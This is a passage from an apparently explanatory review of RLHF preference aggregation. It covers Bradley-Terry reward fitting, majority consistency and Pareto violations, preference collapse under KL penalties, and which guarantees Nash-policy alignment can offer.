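Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the fitted reward ranks c higher. The fit depends mainly on the large differences between a, b and c, which it models with the first feature. c′ has slightly less of that feature, so it scores lower. The two groups like c′ for different reasons, and one set of weights cannot capture both. The fit also violates majority consistency, because the larger group's ranking is the majority ranking and the reward could have represented it.

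The Pareto violation depends on the restricted features. If each response can have any score and labelers compare all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda count and always respects unanimous preferences. It can still violate majority consistency, as in the earlier example where A beats B and C 55% of the time each, B beats C 95% of the time, and B gets the highest fitted reward.

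Ge and colleagues design an alternative rule that satisfies both conditions under the same restriction. It builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. Their rule guarantees the majority ranking only when one exists, so a choice is still necessary when there is a cycle.

### When reward training respects majorities

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reply that these violations need not occur with typical data. Developers usually collect at most one label for each pair, so the recorded preference is 0% or 100%. They prove that reward training then gives the Condorcet winner the highest score, if one exists, and reproduces the majority ranking, if one exists. Developers with several labels per pair can get the same guarantee by replacing each pair's labels with a single majority vote.

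If labelers compare every pair, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by total wins. With one label per pair, a response's total wins equal the number of responses it beats, so a response that beats all the others must come first. In the example with rates of 55%, 55% and 95%, majority voting gives A two wins, B one and C none, so A comes first.

But with one label per pair, the "majority" is a single person. If one randomly chosen labeler judges each pair in that example, A wins both its comparisons only 30% of the time, while B does so 43% of the time. The reward model is therefore more likely to rank B first than to rank A first, even though A is the population's Condorcet winner. Training then fits the recorded labels but not necessarily the population's preferences. Collecting many labels per pair and taking the majority vote would fix this, but labeling would cost more.

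Real reward models may also lose the guarantee because what they learn from one pair affects how they score similar pairs. A thousand slightly different pairs with one label each can affect the model much like one pair with a thousand labels, so the model may still learn the 55% and 95% rates. Another limitation of majority voting is that, with fixed features, any rule that uses only the majorities and produces a weighted sum of features must sometimes violate Pareto optimality, as Ge and colleagues prove.

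### Preference collapse

A method can match every majority preference and still disregard the minority. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a population in which 51% prefer one response and 49% prefer another. Suppose the prompt asks for a drink and the majority prefers coffee to tea. A policy that only maximizes reward always suggests coffee, even if the reward model represents these preferences perfectly. They call it preference collapse when training almost entirely disregards minority preferences.

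The KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. The formula for the best policy gives these results:

| Reference model suggests coffee | β | Trained model suggests coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 51% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.01 | 98% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |

The policy matches the population only in the first row. A smaller penalty exaggerates the majority, while a biased reference model passes on its bias. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one that rewards variety, so that training maximizes

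E[ r(x, y) − log π(y | x) ]

The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp( r(x, y) ), which is 51% for coffee and 49% for tea. The practical version applies this only to responses that resemble natural language, so that the model doesn't produce nonsense for the sake of variety. The KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

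Matching the population's preferences is a good goal for choices between drinks but a bad one for questions of fact. If 30% of labelers preferred a wrong answer to a math problem, a model that matched them would give that answer 30% of the time.

Preference collapse also does not require a cycle, since it can happen with only two responses. A Nash policy would not prevent it either. Coffee is the Condorcet winner, so without a penalty the Nash policy always suggests coffee.

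### What a Nash policy can and cannot guarantee

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, examine which guarantees survive if the payoff in the preference game is not the win rate t but some function Ψ(t) of it. For continuous functions, they find these exact conditions:

| Guarantee | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| The policy always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) is below Ψ(1/2) when t < 1/2, and at least Ψ(1/2) when t > 1/2 |
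| It also mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner | In addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) |
| It gives only responses from the Smith set | In addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) |

The Smith set is the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group. If we add to the running example a gibberish reply that loses to A, B and C, the Smith set is A, B and C, and a policy with the last guarantee never produces gibberish. The ordinary win rate, Ψ(t) = t, meets all three conditions, while squaring the win rate meets only the first two.

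With this approach, a preference model can be wrong about the size of every majority and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it gets the direction of each majority right and gives each of two identical responses a 50% chance of being preferred. The guarantee is weakest when opinion is almost evenly divided, because a small error can reverse the majority the model predicts.

Exactly matching a population's preferences is impossible in general. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth function Ψ that developers could learn guarantees a single equilibrium equal to a chosen target policy, even if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. In the drinks example, the goals conflict because a policy that always gives the Condorcet winner must suggest coffee every time, so it can't suggest tea 49% of the time.

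When the preferences form a cycle, the Nash policy mixes responses, but the mixture may not suit any individual user. For the three consistent labelers, it gives A, B and C a third of the time each, so each labeler gets their favorite response a third of the time and their least favorite just as often. No other fixed mixture would do better on average, because each response is one labeler's favorite, another's second choice and the third's last choice. Only a policy that knows who is asking could give each labeler their favorite.

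Win rates also don't measure how strongly people feel. In the earlier Pell Grant example, if replies that leave out the grant win every comparison by a small majority, the Nash policy always leaves it out.

### Where the two sides differ

Supporters of removing cycles usually assume that there is one right ordering and that labelers sometimes miss it, while those who would keep cycles assume that people differ for good reasons. Each assumption can be right for different prompts. Disagreement between annotators, such as the 37% rate that Xiao and colleagues cite from an OpenAI study, is consistent with both.

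Having the same labelers repeat their comparisons could show whether a cycle comes from error or disagreement. If labelers often reverse their own answers, the cycle is probably error, but if they each repeat their answers and still differ from one another, it is disagreement. Giving them better information would also help, as it did for the Skywork annotators, because it should resolve factual disputes more than disputes about values. Until developers run such checks, they have to choose a method without knowing which kind of cycle they have.

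Even if the disagreement is real, it creates a cycle only when one model has to combine everyone's preferences. A model given the identity of the labeler it was serving could follow that person's ranking, whichever of the three it was. Andrews's penalties fit this approach, since he suggests assigning the model a fixed role and testing its consistency only within that role. A developer could then remove a person's inconsistencies without removing the differences between people. But the developer may not have enough information about each user to do this.

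Some decisions have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a model should help with a risky request. Suppose opinions about refusing, giving partial help and giving full help form a symmetric cycle. The Nash policy would then give full help a third of the time, and a user who asked five times would have an 87% chance of getting it at least once. The developer has to choose one answer for decisions like this, even though a majority would prefer another.
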